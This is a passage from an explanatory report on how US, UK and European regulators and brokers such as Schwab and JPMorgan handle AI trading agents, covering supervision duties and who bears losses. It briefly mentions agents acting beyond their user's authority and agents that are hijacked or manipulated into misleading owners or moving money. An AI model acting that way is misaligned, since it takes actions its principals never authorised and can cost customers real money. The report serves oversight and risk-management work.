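#### What supervisors have said about agents

FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokers, has so far offered guidance on agents instead of new rules. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, FINRA's annual oversight report advises firms to monitor what agents can access, define when a person must review the agents' work, log their actions and decisions, and restrict what they can do. In its own summary, *GenAI*, FINRA also tells firms to consider the risks from AI that their suppliers use.

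Mondaq's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks and Use Cases for Agentic AI* reports FINRA's warning that agents may act beyond their user's authority and that their decisions can be hard to reconstruct. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* gives agents that execute trades as one example and asks firms for feedback to inform future guidance. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* describes clear limits on authority and good logs as emerging baseline expectations, although no formal rule changes had appeared by then.

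On 15 October 2026, FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, said that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that a firm's obligations change materially once an AI system can act. Both views can be right, because the same duty to supervise requires more work when software can place orders.

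In a June 2026 letter, House Democrats asked the SEC how it would deal with AI agents that make similar trades at the same time, and requested a reply by 31 July. The SEC has set up an AI task force but does not appear to have published an answer.

The Bank of England raised the same concern that month in a speech by Sarah Breeden, which Wang and Saxena cite as a warning that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. The speech created no new duties for brokers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does not appear to have issued specific rules for trading agents that customers connect themselves.

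### Who is responsible for a customer's own agent?

Rule 15c3-5 still requires a broker to check orders from an agent a customer has connected. Those checks protect mainly against orders that the account can't support, so the customer has to arrange any check on the agent's evidence. If an order passes the broker's checks and turns out to be a mistake, the customer usually bears the loss.

Some large firms restrict such agents. *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* (Pan, 2026) quotes both firms' October earnings calls. Charles Schwab's chief executive said it was blocking unauthorised agents that tried to log in as clients. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that customers who give an outside agent access to their accounts should understand that "there's a liability transfer". A court might not accept the bank's position in every case.

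Europe also distinguishes between a service that a firm provides and an agent that a customer builds. The Swedish article *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI*, from Realtid, explains that a licensed firm that manages shares by algorithm must assess whether the service suits its customers, handle their complaints and take responsibility towards them. A saver who builds their own agent loses that protection, and the Swedish financial regulator does not supervise private individuals' agents.

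Responsibility is less clear when a broker supplies the agent, as Robinhood now does, but lets the customer write its instructions. The broker chooses the models and runs the software, so FINRA's advice on access, logs and restrictions applies more directly than it does to an outside agent. The customer could still be responsible for an unwise strategy, while the broker might be responsible for a hijacked tool or a limit that failed.

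Schwab plans to give outside models narrower access. They would connect through MCP and could read balances or research, but Schwab would block riskier actions such as moving money. A manipulated agent could still mislead its owner, but it could not transfer the owner's cash to a stranger.
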